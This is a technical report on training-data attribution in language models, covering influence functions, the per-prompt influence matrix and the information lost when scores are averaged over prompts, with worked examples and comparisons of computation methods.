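# Per-prompt influence behind averaged training-data attribution scores

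## Influence scores, behavior rates and the table behind the average

Training-data attribution methods estimate how a machine-learning model's behavior would change if particular training documents had carried more or less weight in its training. Researchers use them to trace unwanted outputs back to the data and to decide which documents to filter out. Early work explained single predictions, such as the label a classifier gave to one image. With language models, interest has moved toward dispositions, such as a tendency to refuse requests or give harmful advice, which show up only over many prompts. Researchers usually average over the prompts to give each document one score. That score summarizes the document's entries in a table with one entry for every pair of prompt and document, but the usual computation never produces the table.

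### The influence function

The direct way to learn how a document affected a model is to delete it, retrain the model and compare the results, but retraining a language model once per document is infeasible. In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, Koh and Liang (2017) brought influence functions, an older tool from robust statistics, into deep learning. An influence function measures how fast the trained model changes as the weight on one document changes slightly from its normal value.

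Write $\ell_i(\theta)$ for the training loss on document $i$, which for a language model measures how badly the parameters $\theta$ predict its text. Suppose training minimizes the weighted sum $\sum_i w_i \ell_i(\theta)$. Ordinary training sets every weight to 1, and setting $w_i = 0$ deletes document $i$. At the minimum the weighted gradients cancel, so $\sum_j w_j \nabla \ell_j(\theta) = 0$. Raise $w_i$ a little and the parameters have to shift until the sum is zero again. Differentiating the condition gives $\nabla \ell_i + H \, d\theta/dw_i = 0$, where $H$, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the total training loss. Solve for the shift, apply the chain rule to any number $f(\theta)$ that measures a behavior, and the result is the influence function:

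$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial w_i} = -\,\nabla f(\theta)^\top \, H^{-1} \, \nabla \ell_i(\theta)$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The document gradient $\nabla \ell_i$ points in the direction in which the loss on the document rises fastest. Training on the document pushes the parameters the opposite way, hence the minus sign. The inverse Hessian determines how far that push moves them in each direction. Koh and Liang describe it as the "resistance" of the other training points. The more sharply the loss on those points curves in a direction, the less a push moves the parameters that way. If the curvature is 100 in one direction and 1 in another, equal pushes move the parameters a hundred times further along the second. The query gradient $\nabla f$ points in the direction in which the behavior score rises fastest, and the final product measures how much of the movement lies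 along it.

Deleting the document changes its weight by −1, so the predicted effect is the influence with its sign reversed. Koh and Liang's scores differ only in using the average loss instead of the sum, which makes them $n$ times larger for $n$ documents and turns deletion into a weight change of $-1/n$.

The derivation assumes that training reached a true minimum and that $H$ is invertible there. Neural networks usually violate both assumptions, as Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) point out in *Under the Influence*. The standard fix is to replace $H$ with a related matrix that has no negative eigenvalues and add a small constant to its diagonal ("damping"), as Heo, Rosser and Kim (2026) do in *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection*. For a language model, that matrix is still far too large to invert. In *Studying Large Language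 Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) applied influence functions to models of up to 52 billion parameters by using EK-FAC, a layer-by-layer approximation of the curvature.

The repaired formula no longer estimates exactly what retraining would do. Grosse and colleagues interpret it as the response of a model that adjusts to the extra weight on the document while staying close to its current parameters and outputs, and they expect it to miss large reorganizations inside the network. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) note in *MAGIC* that the exact influence has no closed form in deep learning, so most methods approximate it. Their method computes it by differentiating through the whole training run.

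### Turning a disposition into a number

The formula requires $f$ to be a single differentiable number, and a disposition is not one. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) studied emergent misalignment, the finding that fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model misbehave in unrelated contexts. They gave each fine-tuned model 44 prompts, sampled 10 replies to each prompt, and had another language model score every reply from 0 to 9. Replies scoring below 3 counted as misaligned. The share of such replies is the model's misalignment rate, which was about 45% for a model fine-tuned on bad career advice.

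People want to explain that rate, but it works poorly as $f$. A small change in a reply's score has no effect on the rate unless the score crosses the threshold, and with ten replies, a single prompt's rate can only change in steps of ten percentage points. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (Dai, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) deals with the same problem in grammar. Its models had to prefer the grammatical sentence in a pair with a minimal difference, and the gradient of accuracy on such pairs is zero wherever it is defined. The rate therefore needs a smooth substitute, which we call the behavior score and calculate for each prompt.

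The simplest behavior score is the log-probability of a fixed reply. Grosse and colleagues used it to ask which documents made an assistant more likely to answer that it did not consent to being shut down. But a document can raise the probability of a reply just by sharing its vocabulary. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) argue that attribution from a single example leans toward such surface matches, and that one reply cannot capture a trait like sycophancy, which can be expressed in many ways. These problems are a reason to use many prompts, and also to score the difference between the log-probabilities of two replies, because whatever the replies share tends to cancel. Dai and colleagues build their score from such a difference. Sindlinger and colleagues compute influence on the correct and incorrect sentences separately and then subtract, which is equivalent to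 computing influence on the difference as long as neither score has been rescaled first.

For open-ended behavior there may be no natural pair of replies, and then the judge can supply the contrast. Paulo and colleagues take the ten replies to a prompt, subtract the prompt's mean judge score from each reply's score $s_r$, and use the remainders as weights on the gradients of the replies' log-probabilities. Up to a constant, the query gradient for prompt $q$ is

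$$v_q = \sum_{r=1}^{10} (s_r - \bar{s}) \, \nabla_\theta \log p(\text{reply}_r \mid \text{prompt}_q)$$

Moving the parameters along $v_q$ makes high-scoring replies more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. (The judge gives low scores to misaligned replies, so $v_q$ needs its sign flipped if misalignment is the behavior.) *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) includes a version of this recipe in its open-source attribution library. The recipe has a side effect that matters when looking at individual prompts. If all ten replies to a prompt get the same score, every weight is zero, and so is every document's influence on that prompt. These zeros result from the lack of score variation in the sample, and a larger sample might give nonzero values.

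Training-example influences depend on the behavior score being measured, so two influence tables can disagree without either being wrong. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the choice of score matters on FashionMNIST, a collection of small clothing images, using a model simple enough to allow exact answers. It ranked training examples by their effect on four different scores for the same query. A soft margin gave the same ranking as the loss, while a hard margin and the raw output for the correct class gave clearly different ones. Because the effects were computed exactly, these differences did not come from approximation error.

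### The influence matrix

Take $k$ prompts with behavior scores $f_1, \dots, f_k$ and $n$ training documents. The influence matrix $Y$ has one row per prompt and one column per document:

$$Y_{qi} = \frac{\partial f_q}{\partial w_i}$$

A positive entry means more weight on document $i$ raises the behavior on prompt $q$. Each row is one prompt's influence profile. Paulo and colleagues used 44 prompts and training sets of 5,900 documents each, so the table for one training set would have 259,600 entries.

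Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, write the matrix as a product of two factors. Let $V$ hold the query gradients $v_1, \dots, v_k$ as columns, where $v_q = \nabla f_q$, and let $J$ hold the response of the parameters to each document's weight, so that column $i$ of $J$ is $d\theta/dw_i$. Then

$$Y = V^\top J$$

In the influence-function approximation, column $i$ of $J$ is $-H^{-1}\nabla \ell_i$. All prompts share $J$, so any difference between two rows comes from the query gradients. A document can have positive influence on one prompt and negative influence on another, because extra weight on it shifts the parameters in one fixed direction, and that shift can have a positive dot product with one prompt's query gradient and a negative one with another's.

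Some papers swap the table's rows and columns. For example, *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu and colleagues, 2025) puts training examples in rows and queries in columns.

### Why the average comes so cheaply

Suppose the quantity of interest is a weighted average of behavior scores, $\bar{f} = \sum_q c_q f_q$. The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, so the query gradient of $\bar{f}$ is $Vc$, where $c$ is the vector of weights. Put that into the factorization:

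$$(Vc)^\top J = c^\top V^\top J = c^\top Y$$

A document's influence on a weighted average over prompts equals the average of its influences on each prompt, with the same weights. When every weight $c_q$ is $1/k$, this is the prompt-averaged score, the mean of the document's column in the table.

Someone who wants only the average can skip computing the rows and instead add up the query gradients, apply the inverse Hessian once, and take one product with each document gradient. Quirke and colleagues offer the mean or the sum of query gradients as a standard setting in their library. Dai and colleagues combine between 307 and 462 sentence pairs into a single gradient for each grammatical phenomenon. Averaging first saves even more computation with exact methods, which otherwise need a separate backward pass through training for every prompt.

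The shortcut also works reasonably well for its intended purpose. When Dai and colleagues removed the 60,000 highest-ranked sentences that were not direct evidence of a phenomenon and retrained the model, accuracy on held-out pairs fell by a median of about 12 points more than it did after removing a matched random set.

But the calculation averages the query gradients into one vector before it scores any document. It produces only $n$ numbers, and the $kn$ entries cannot be recovered from them. For example, a document with influences of +4 and −4 on two prompts gets a score of zero, as does a document with no influence on either.

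The average sometimes weights prompts unequally. Dai and colleagues pass each margin $m$ through a logistic loss before averaging, which multiplies the pair's gradient by $\sigma(-m)$, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks as the model grows more confident in the right answer. The factor is about 0.05 at a margin of 3 and about 0.95 at −3. Every entry in a row gets the same positive factor, so the logistic step preserves disagreements in sign between prompts, but it substantially changes which prompts dominate the mean. Scaling each query gradient to unit length before adding has a similar effect. The identity still holds for the rescaled rows.

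### Signs in the literature

The meaning of a positive score depends on whether the score gives the effect of adding weight to a document or of removing it, and on whether $f$ is a behavior or a loss, which falls as the behavior gets more likely. Changing one of these choices reverses the sign, and changing both restores it. Koh and Liang report how giving a document more weight changes the test loss, so their positive scores mark documents that hurt the prediction. Dai and colleagues and Sindlinger and colleagues report how removing a document changes a loss, so their positive scores mark documents that support the behavior, as they do in this report. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) gives positive scores the same meaning by putting a minus sign in front of the loss-based score. Heo and colleagues print the formula without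 the minus sign for any $f$, so the meaning of a positive score depends on which $f$ is used.

Reversing the sign of every entry in the table doesn't affect comparisons between prompts, because entries that had opposite signs still do. But the sign convention has to be the same in every row. If the behavior is refusal, the contrast has to be refusal minus compliance on every prompt, or some entries will differ in sign only because the contrast was defined differently.

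### Checking scores against retraining

*TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) proposed the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which has become the standard test of attribution scores. To compute it, researchers draw many random, equal-sized subsets of the training data and retrain a model on each. For a given prompt, they predict each model's behavior score by adding up the attribution scores of the documents in its subset. The LDS for that prompt is the Spearman rank correlation between the predicted and measured scores, which is 1 if the two orders agree completely and around 0 if they are unrelated. Papers normally report the mean LDS over prompts.

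Retraining on the same subset with a new random seed gives a somewhat different model. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) therefore defines the target as the expected score over seeds, estimated in practice by averaging several runs. Noise that remains after averaging biases the LDS toward zero. Prompts measured on the same retrained model also share its noise, so their errors are not independent.

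Quirke and colleagues measured the LDS of three methods on GPT-2, a small language model, which they fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. They retrained it 400 times and averaged over 50 queries. EK-FAC influence functions reached 0.257. SOURCE, which follows the training run in a few coarse segments, reached 0.387, and MAGIC, which uses exact differentiation, reached 0.983. An LDS of 0.257 means that ordinary influence scores help predict what retraining would do, but not well enough to rely on a single entry.

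*Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) notes that ranks ignore size, so even predictions with a high LDS can be wrong by a factor of ten. The LDS also does not determine where zero lies. Adding the same constant to every score in a row can change the sign of some entries, but because the subsets are all the same size, every prediction moves by the same amount and the ranking does not change. Chen and colleagues found in their experiments that the rows of the true table average out close to zero, which limits how large such an offset could be without being noticed. Still, a high LDS is not evidence that the signs are right, which matters when asking whether a document helps on one prompt and hurts on another.

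## What the average keeps and what it discards

To first order, the prompt-averaged score correctly measures how much the mean behavior score would change if a document carried slightly more weight. Often that is all people want to know. Kowal and colleagues count any differentiable function of the parameters as a behavior, and their example is the sum of a model's losses over a test set. In the survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), Hammoudeh and Lowd call a document's effect on such a set its "joint influence" and note that most attribution methods, not only influence functions, compute it as a simple sum over the test cases.

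These pooled scores seem to carry information about what training on the data does. When Paulo and colleagues removed the highest-scoring 20% of their bad career advice and retrained, the misalignment rate fell from about 45% to 40%. Removing the lowest-scoring 20% raised it to almost 55%, and removing a random 20% barely changed it.

The qualifier "to first order" matters when many documents are removed at once. Hammoudeh and Lowd report that deleting a group of related documents often has a larger effect than the sum of their individual influences. This error comes from applying estimates for small changes to a large one, so it affects the entries of the full table as well as their averages. Averaging adds a separate problem, because very different columns can have the same mean.

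### Splitting a column into its mean and its deviations

Write $\bar{Y}_i$ for the mean of document $i$'s column, so that each entry is the mean plus a deviation. Square the entries and add them up. The cross terms vanish because the deviations sum to zero, which leaves

$$\sum_{q=1}^{k} Y_{qi}^2 \;=\; k\,\bar{Y}_i^2 \;+\; \sum_{q=1}^{k} \left(Y_{qi} - \bar{Y}_i\right)^2$$

The prompt-averaged score determines the first term but contains no information about the second. The difference between a document's influence on prompt $q$ and on prompt $r$ is $Y_{qi} - Y_{ri}$. The mean cancels out of this difference, so any comparison between prompts depends only on the deviations.

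The sign of a document's score on a prompt depends on the document's mean score and the prompt's deviation from it. With a mean of 10, deviations of +6 and −6 give scores of 16 and 4, so the document raises the behavior on every prompt. With a mean of 2, the same deviations give scores of 8 and −4, so it raises the behavior on some prompts and lowers it on others.

The split also gives a test for mixed signs. If all $k$ entries in a column have the same sign, the square of their sum is at least as large as the sum of their squares, so the mean term accounts for at least $1/k$ of the total. A share below $1/k$ therefore proves that the column has mixed signs, provided the entries are exact. Errors in estimated entries also inflate the deviations, so a low share in a real table may be partly noise. The test misses many reversals. For example, a document with scores of +10 on five prompts and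 −1 on a sixth has mixed signs, but the mean term accounts for 80% of its squared influence.

### Six prompts and five documents

Suppose the behavior is refusal, and the behavior score on every prompt is refusal minus compliance. Prompts A1 to A3 ask for help with something dangerous. Prompts B1 to B3 are harmless questions that happen to sound alarming. Five training documents have these influences:

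| | d1 | d2 | d3 | d4 | d5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | +2 | +6 | +9 | 0 | −1 |
| A2 | +2 | +6 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| A3 | +2 | +6 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| B1 | +2 | −6 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| B2 | +2 | −6 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| B3 | +2 | −6 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| **Prompt-averaged score** | **2** | **0** | **1.5** | **0** | **−1** |
| Sum of squares | 24 | 216 | 81 | 0 | 6 |
| Held by the mean | 24 | 0 | 13.5 | 0 | 6 |
| Held by the deviations | 0 | 216 | 67.5 | 0 | 0 |

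The squared influences in the table add up to 327, and the means account for 43.5 of that, or 13%. Most of the rest comes from d2, which has an average score of zero. By the linear estimate, deleting d2 would lower the refusal score by 6 on every dangerous request and raise it by 6 on every harmless question. In this example, d2 teaches the model to tell the two apart, which is probably what its developer wants most, but a ranking by average places it level with d4, whose deletion would change nothing.

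d1 and d3 also have similar averages, 2 and 1.5, but d1 raises refusal on every prompt and d3 affects only one. The mean accounts for 13.5 of the 81 in d3's sum of squares, or one sixth. That is the lowest share possible for six entries that never disagree in sign, so d3 sits exactly on the boundary of the sign test.

The 13% comes from numbers invented to make the arithmetic easy, so it is not an estimate of how much the average obscures in a real model.

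### Four kinds of document

The example has four kinds of document. A uniform document, like d1 or d5, has about the same influence on every prompt, so the average describes its influence completely. A mixed-sign document, like d2, raises the behavior on some prompts and lowers it on others. A specialist, like d3, has a large influence on a few prompts and almost none on the rest. An inert document, like d4, has almost no influence on any prompt.

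Averaging cancels a mixed-sign document's positive and negative entries against each other, and it dilutes a specialist's few large entries. The dilution gets worse as the prompt set grows. A single entry of 9 gives a score of 1.5 over six prompts, but only 0.2 over the 44 prompts that Paulo and colleagues used. Most real columns will fall somewhere between these kinds, and a document can be both a specialist and mixed-sign, with +9 on one prompt, −9 on another and zero on the rest.

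The closest published scheme comes from work on classifiers. In *What Is The Performance Ceiling of My Classifier?*, Nahin, Xiao and colleagues (2025) give each training example a vector with one influence per class. An example helps all classes if every influence is positive, and they count it as harmful to all classes if every influence is zero or negative, which would put d4 in the harmful group. Examples with mixed signs fall in "tradeoff regions", where keeping or removing the example helps some classes at the expense of others. The scheme uses only the signs, so it doesn't separate specialists from uniform documents. Each influence also pools all the validation examples of a class, which hides any reversal within that class.

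Some evidence suggests that specialists are common, at least in image classification. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020), Feldman and Zhang found 1,641 pairs of images in ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, in which a memorized training image significantly improved the model's accuracy on a particular test image. The pairs involved 1,462 test images, 1,298 of which had only one training image with a significant influence on them. This doesn't show how many test images each training image influenced. But the 1,462 test images are only 2.92% of the test set, so no training image in these pairs can have significantly influenced more than that. Each may still have had many small influences below the cutoff.

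### The score depends on the mix of prompts

An average over prompts depends on which prompts someone chose to include. Half of the prompts in the example are of type A. If 80% were of type A, with the weight spread equally within each type, d2 would score $0.8 \times 6 - 0.2 \times 6 = 3.6$ and d3 would score 2.4. Both would overtake d1, which stays at 2. If 80% were of type B instead, d2 would score −3.6 and look like the strongest suppressor of refusal in the training set. With a share $p$ of type A prompts, d2 scores $12p - 6$ and d3 scores $3p$, so all three documents tie when $p$ is two thirds.

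None of the entries changes in any of this. Move the prompt weights from $c$ to $c'$, where both sets of weights sum to one, and document $i$'s score changes by

$$\sum_q (c'_q - c_q)\,Y_{qi} \;=\; \sum_q (c'_q - c_q)\left(Y_{qi} - \bar{Y}_i\right)$$

Because the weight changes sum to zero, the mean drops out, and the deviations that averaging discards determine how far a score would move on a different set of prompts. Documents with uniform influence across prompts keep the same score under any mix. How much d2 raises refusal depends on which requests the model gets and in what proportions.

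The mix of questions in an evaluation often depends on how researchers happened to assemble it. Paulo and colleagues took their 44 questions from two earlier papers and sorted them into three groups: everyday interpersonal advice, persona and worldview, and safety and harm. The fine-tuned models misbehaved more often on the safety questions, which, like the training data, more often ask for advice. The persona questions were the least like the training data. A different balance between the groups would change the overall misalignment rate and the score of any document whose influence differs from group to group.

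Even near-identical prompts can lead a model to different choices. In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026) had language models choose between pairs of names, numbers or invented cities, using 50 wordings of the question that mean roughly the same thing. Each wording covered the same 200 pairs in both orders. The models' preferences, such as for larger numbers, varied between wordings by more than chance could explain, and some reversed. When asked which option it would "put first", the model overwhelmingly picked the one that came first in the alphabet. These results describe the models' choices, not the training data that caused them, and two wordings could produce different choices but have similar influence profiles. Still, the results are a good reason not to assume that one wording can represent the rest.

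### Sizes depend on the scale, signs do not

The choice of behavior score can unintentionally change how much each prompt counts in the average. Suppose a model refuses one prompt 50% of the time and another 1% of the time. One could measure refusal by its rate $p$, or by its log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is closer to what a difference between two log-probabilities measures. A small shift $\delta$ in log-odds changes the rate by about $p(1-p)\,\delta$, so a shift of 0.2 moves the 50% rate by about 5 percentage points and the 1% rate by about 0.2 points.

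If a document's influence is +0.2 on the first prompt and −0.2 on the second, in log-odds, its average influence is zero. Measured as changes in rate, it adds 5 points on the first prompt and subtracts 0.2 points on the second, for an average of +2.4 points. Both averages are correct, but they weight the prompts differently. Averaging rates amounts to averaging log-odds with weights proportional to $p(1-p)$, which here counts the first prompt about 25 times as heavily as the second.

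The better scale depends on the purpose. The average rate is the right measure if every bad reply does the same harm. But if the rare behavior is the concern, the rate scale gives very little weight to a document that cuts that behavior by almost a fifth, as this one does on the second prompt.

Rows can also differ in scale without anyone intending it. Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Influence-based Instruction Tuning Data Selection for Balanced Learning of Diverse Capabilities*, computed the full table for a set of fine-tuning data and test prompts from seven benchmarks. They found that influence scores were orders of magnitude larger on some tasks than on others, and that the scale varied a lot between prompts of the same task. A plain average over such rows mostly reflects the rows with the largest scores. To correct for this, they subtract each prompt's mean influence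 and divide by its standard deviation. Dividing doesn't change any signs, but subtracting the mean changes some of them, because a positive score now means only that a document's influence is above the mean for that prompt.

Vitel and Chhabra (2025), in *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, call the two problems "compensation", where opposing contributions cancel, and "dominance", where large scores outweigh small ones. They tried replacing the mean with ranks, and with a vote in which each validation example votes against the training examples that help it least. When they removed the 30% of training data with the lowest combined scores and retrained the language model Mistral 7B, voting generally beat the mean for two of their three attribution methods and did worse for the third. They combined scores across the model's layers as well as across validation examples, so the gain can't all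 be credited to better handling of disagreement between prompts.

Replacing influences with ranks removes dominance but still leaves one number per document. In the six-prompt example, let a document's rank on each prompt be the number of documents with lower influence. The ranks sum to 11 for d2 and 9 for d4, so the two remain hard to tell apart. Voting separates them better, because if each prompt casts one vote against its lowest document, d2 gets three votes and d4 gets none. But d5 also gets three, so the vote totals don't distinguish d2, whose influence is mixed-sign, from d5, whose influence is uniform.

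Replacing a prompt's score $f_q$ by $g(f_q)$, where $g$ is any smooth function with a positive slope, multiplies the whole row by the positive number $g'(f_q)$, as with the logistic step in the grammar study. This can change the sizes of the entries but not their signs, even if each prompt has a different $g$. So d2 has positive influence on the A prompts and negative influence on the B prompts whether refusal is measured in rates, log-odds or anything else that rises with them. The sign of d2's average can change, because it depends on the relative sizes of the rows. A document's average is sure to keep its sign under every rescaling only if no two of its entries have opposite signs.

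Geneticists have long dealt with this problem, with gene variants in place of documents and environments in place of prompts. *Choice of phenotype scale is critical in biobank-based G×E tests* (Costantino, Fonseca and colleagues, 2026) examined cases where genetic effects on a trait seem to differ between the sexes. For height, the difference was highly significant in centimeters but disappeared on a log scale. A variant that makes people 1% taller adds more centimeters in men because men are taller on average. Across 32 traits, 46% of the significant differences between the sexes vanished under some power transformation. But when a variant raises a trait in one environment and lowers it in another, no increasing transformation can remove the reversal. *Modeling the link between the plausibility of statements and the truth effect* explains that psychologists face the same issue with yes-or-no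 judgments, where two factors whose effects add up on one scale can seem to interact on another.

In an influence table, a document's scores of +1 on one prompt and +5 on another may therefore differ only because of the units. Costantino and colleagues don't conclude that such differences are meaningless (the height result suggests that genes act on height multiplicatively). A difference in size between prompts can be informative, but unlike a difference in sign, it requires a good reason to trust the scale.

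The guarantee covers rescaling one score, but not switching to a different quantity. Li and colleagues compared the signs of exact effects in their clothing-image experiment. Loss and soft margin agreed on every sign, as they should, because one is an increasing function of the other once both are oriented the same way. Loss and hard margin agreed on 82% of signs, while loss and the raw output for the correct class agreed on only 57%, not much better than chance. A poorly chosen score can therefore produce reversals that the disposition itself doesn't have.

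The other limit applies when a behavior score is itself an average over several replies. Transforming the final average is safe, but transforming each reply's score before averaging can flip the sign, just as rescaling rows can flip the average over prompts. Applying a cutoff to a judge's scores transforms them before averaging, so a document could raise the mean score of the replies to a prompt while pushing more of them below the cutoff for misalignment. Paulo and colleagues say their overall results looked much the same with mean scores as with the cutoff. That is reassuring about the totals, but single entries could still differ in sign.

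### Cancellation across documents is a different effect

The attribution literature already has a "cancellation effect" that is easy to confuse with the one described here. *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence* (Yeh, Taly and colleagues, 2022) reports that, on a single test example, the contributions of different training documents often have opposite signs and largely cancel. Most documents then have large scores even though the total is small, which makes it hard to pick out the ones that matter.

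That cancellation occurs between entries in the same row of the influence matrix, whereas averaging over prompts cancels entries in the same column. On prompt B1 the entries are +2, −6, 0, 0 and −1, which sum to −5, although their absolute values sum to 9. Either effect can occur without the other. If d2 were the only document, each row would have a single entry and nothing to cancel, but d2's column would still sum to zero. If the training set had just two documents, one at +2 on every prompt and one at −2 on every prompt, each row would sum to zero, but each document's average would equal its influence on every prompt.

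Yeh and colleagues treat the effect as a defect of certain parameters. For a given set of parameters, they divide the total size of the training examples' gradients by how far the parameters moved in training. In a small news classifier, this ratio was 16,789 for the bias terms, which receive gradients from almost every example, and 2,555 for the other weights. They recommend computing influence from parameters with low ratios, especially the word embeddings in a language model's first layer.

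When Vitel and Chhabra retested the idea on larger models, they found little or no correlation between a layer's ratio and the accuracy of models retrained after filtering with that layer's scores. They also proved that adding a parameter with extreme cancellation can widen the gap between a clean and a mislabeled example. They filtered data for a whole validation set, while Yeh and colleagues looked at individual predictions, so the results don't directly contradict each other. Still, they make the ratio a weak guide to which layers to use. This dispute is about how best to estimate an entry, and d2 would still average to zero even if every entry were exact.

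## Computing the full table and comparing its rows

An average over prompts needs only one query gradient, whereas the full table needs one for each prompt, and each must go through the calculation separately. With ordinary influence functions, this adds only a modest amount of computation, because most of the work is the same for every prompt. With exact methods, the computation grows in proportion to the number of prompts.

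### One pass over the documents

Start by choosing $k$ prompts and a behavior score for each, oriented the same way on every prompt, and compute the query gradient $v_q$ of each score at the trained parameters. The inverse Hessian can act on the document gradients or on the query gradients, since $H$ is symmetric and the product comes out the same. There are usually far fewer prompts than documents, so apply it to the queries and keep the results, $r_q = H^{-1} v_q$. Then go through the training documents once. A forward and a backward pass through the model give the gradient of document $i$, and its dot products with the stored vectors fill a whole column of the table:

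$$Y_{qi} = -\,r_q^\top \nabla \ell_i \qquad \text{for } q = 1, \dots, k$$

Computing a document's gradient takes the same amount of compute whether it is used in one dot product or eighty, and the dot products take little compute compared with the backward pass. The finished table is also small, since eighty prompts by five million documents makes 400 million numbers, or 1.6 gigabytes at four bytes each. Anyone who runs the pass over the documents to get an average could also get each prompt's row with little extra compute, as long as all the query gradients fit in memory.

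The query gradients often don't fit in memory together. Each has as many entries as the model has parameters, so for a model with 7 billion parameters, one gradient takes 14 gigabytes at two bytes per entry, and eighty take more than a terabyte. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) ran into this limit when scoring five million pretraining documents for models of 7 and 35 billion parameters. The study could make only one pass over the documents, and memory limited it to about 80 questions per model, even with compressed query gradients. Computing the document gradients still took the most time. Ranking a full pretraining set for a single question takes about as much computation as pretraining itself, so the study used a sample.

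Fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, eases both problems. Paulo and colleagues computed gradients only for those weights. They then shortened each module's gradient by random projection, which multiplies it by a random matrix and roughly preserves dot products. The 44 shortened query gradients take up little space.

### Storing compressed document gradients

The procedure above discards each document gradient after use, so adding a prompt later requires another full pass. The library from Quirke and colleagues can stream gradients this way, saving only the scores on prompts fixed in advance, with no need for compression. It can also save the document gradients to disk as an index that can score new prompts at any time, but for a large training set only heavily compressed gradients will fit.

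In *LoRIF*, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) looked for a better way to compress gradients. Earlier methods such as LoGRA multiply each layer's gradient matrix on both sides by a random matrix, which leaves a smaller matrix with $d_2$ rows and $d_1$ columns. Larger matrices give better scores, but disk space grows with $d_1 d_2$, and in one test loading gradients took 96% of LoGRA's scoring time. LoRIF approximates the smaller matrix by a product $uv^\top$, where $u$ and $v$ have $c$ columns each, and stores only $u$ and $v$, which takes $c(d_1 + d_2)$ numbers. With $d_1 = d_2 = 100$ and $c = 1$, that is 200 numbers instead of 10,000. LoRIF also keeps only the strongest directions of the curvature and treats all the others alike, which avoids storing a matrix whose size grows with the square of $d_1 d_2$.

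They tested this on GPT-2 with 487 prompts and 232,585 training sequences, a table of 113 million entries:

| Method | Stored on disk | Time to score all prompts | LDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC, recomputing document gradients | 2.1 GiB | 20 hours | 0.39 |
| LoGRA | 575 GiB | 211 seconds | 0.31 |
| LoRIF, $c = 32$ | 511 GiB | 287 seconds | 0.34 |
| LoRIF, $c = 1$ | 17 GiB | 26 seconds | 0.21 |

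The times exclude preparation, which took between 37 minutes and 7 hours. The last row shows how much accuracy the strongest compression loses. With the same projection and curvature settings but no thin factors, the LDS was 0.35 and the index took up 2,298 GiB. With $c = 1$, the stored factors hold only 30% to 38% of the squared size of a typical projected gradient in GPT-2. That may be good enough for finding the documents that matter most to a prompt, but it's risky for deciding whether a single entry is positive or negative. In a smaller test of individual entries, Li, Le and colleagues deleted 50 documents one at a time and averaged the effects over 50 pairs of training runs. LoRIF's scores had a mean rank correlation of 0.40 with the measured effects, compared with 0.36 for LoGRA.

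For OLMo 3 7B, an open language model with 2.2 million fine-tuning examples, building the index took 72 hours on one GPU. Scoring 1,000 prompts then took under eight minutes. Nearly all of the 72 hours went to computing the document gradients, which the index still requires, but only once.

*DAUNCE* (Pan, Ye and colleagues, 2025) fills the table without attribution gradients. It continues training a model many times with random perturbations and records the loss on every prompt and every document each time. If the losses on a prompt and a document tend to rise and fall together, the document gets a high score for that prompt. An extra prompt requires only one evaluation per perturbed model. On a small image classifier, the scores did about as well as EK-FAC influence functions in LDS. But the entries come from a limited sample of models. With 100 models, chance alone typically produces correlations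 of about 0.1 in either direction, so the signs of weak entries are unreliable.

### Exact rows by differentiating through training

Influence functions use only the final model, but computing an exact row requires following a small change in each document's weight through every later training step. Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024) explain in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* that differentiating backward through the run requires the parameters at every step, which is too much to store for a large model. Their method, SOURCE, uses six checkpoints and treats the gradients and curvature as statistically constant between them.

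MAGIC recomputes the missing states instead. Let $s_t$ be the state of training after $t$ steps (the parameters and the optimizer's running averages), and let $h_t$ be the update that turns $s_t$ into $s_{t+1}$. MAGIC starts from $\Delta_T$, the gradient of the behavior score with respect to the final state, and works backward:

$$\Delta_t = \left(\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial s_t}\right)^{\!\top} \Delta_{t+1}, \qquad Y_q^\top = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \left(\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial w}\right)^{\!\top} \Delta_{t+1}$$

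At each step, $\Delta_{t+1}$ is the sensitivity of the final score to the state after that step. Multiplying it by the effect of the document weights on the update gives that step's contribution to the row. Summing these contributions over all steps gives the exact influence profile.

The backward pass needs the training states in reverse order. In *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) recreate them by saving a few states and rerunning short stretches of training from the nearest saved state. If the algorithm splits a run of 10,000 steps into ten segments, each segment into ten more, and so on, it holds about 40 states at a time and does about five runs' worth of training. Quirke and colleagues propose storing more states, on the order of the square root of the number of steps, so that computation grows only in proportion to the length of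 the run.

Only the starting vector $\Delta_T$ depends on the prompt, but it has to pass back through every step, so each prompt needs its own backward run, or "replay". In practice, a replay takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. For a single test image, *MAGIC* reports 15 minutes on one GPU, while EK-FAC and TRAK took 20 to 100 times as long. However, those two methods take about the same time for any number of prompts, whereas MAGIC needs another replay for each one. Exact rows for 44 prompts would take as much computation as 132 to 220 training runs, compared with three to five for the exact average.

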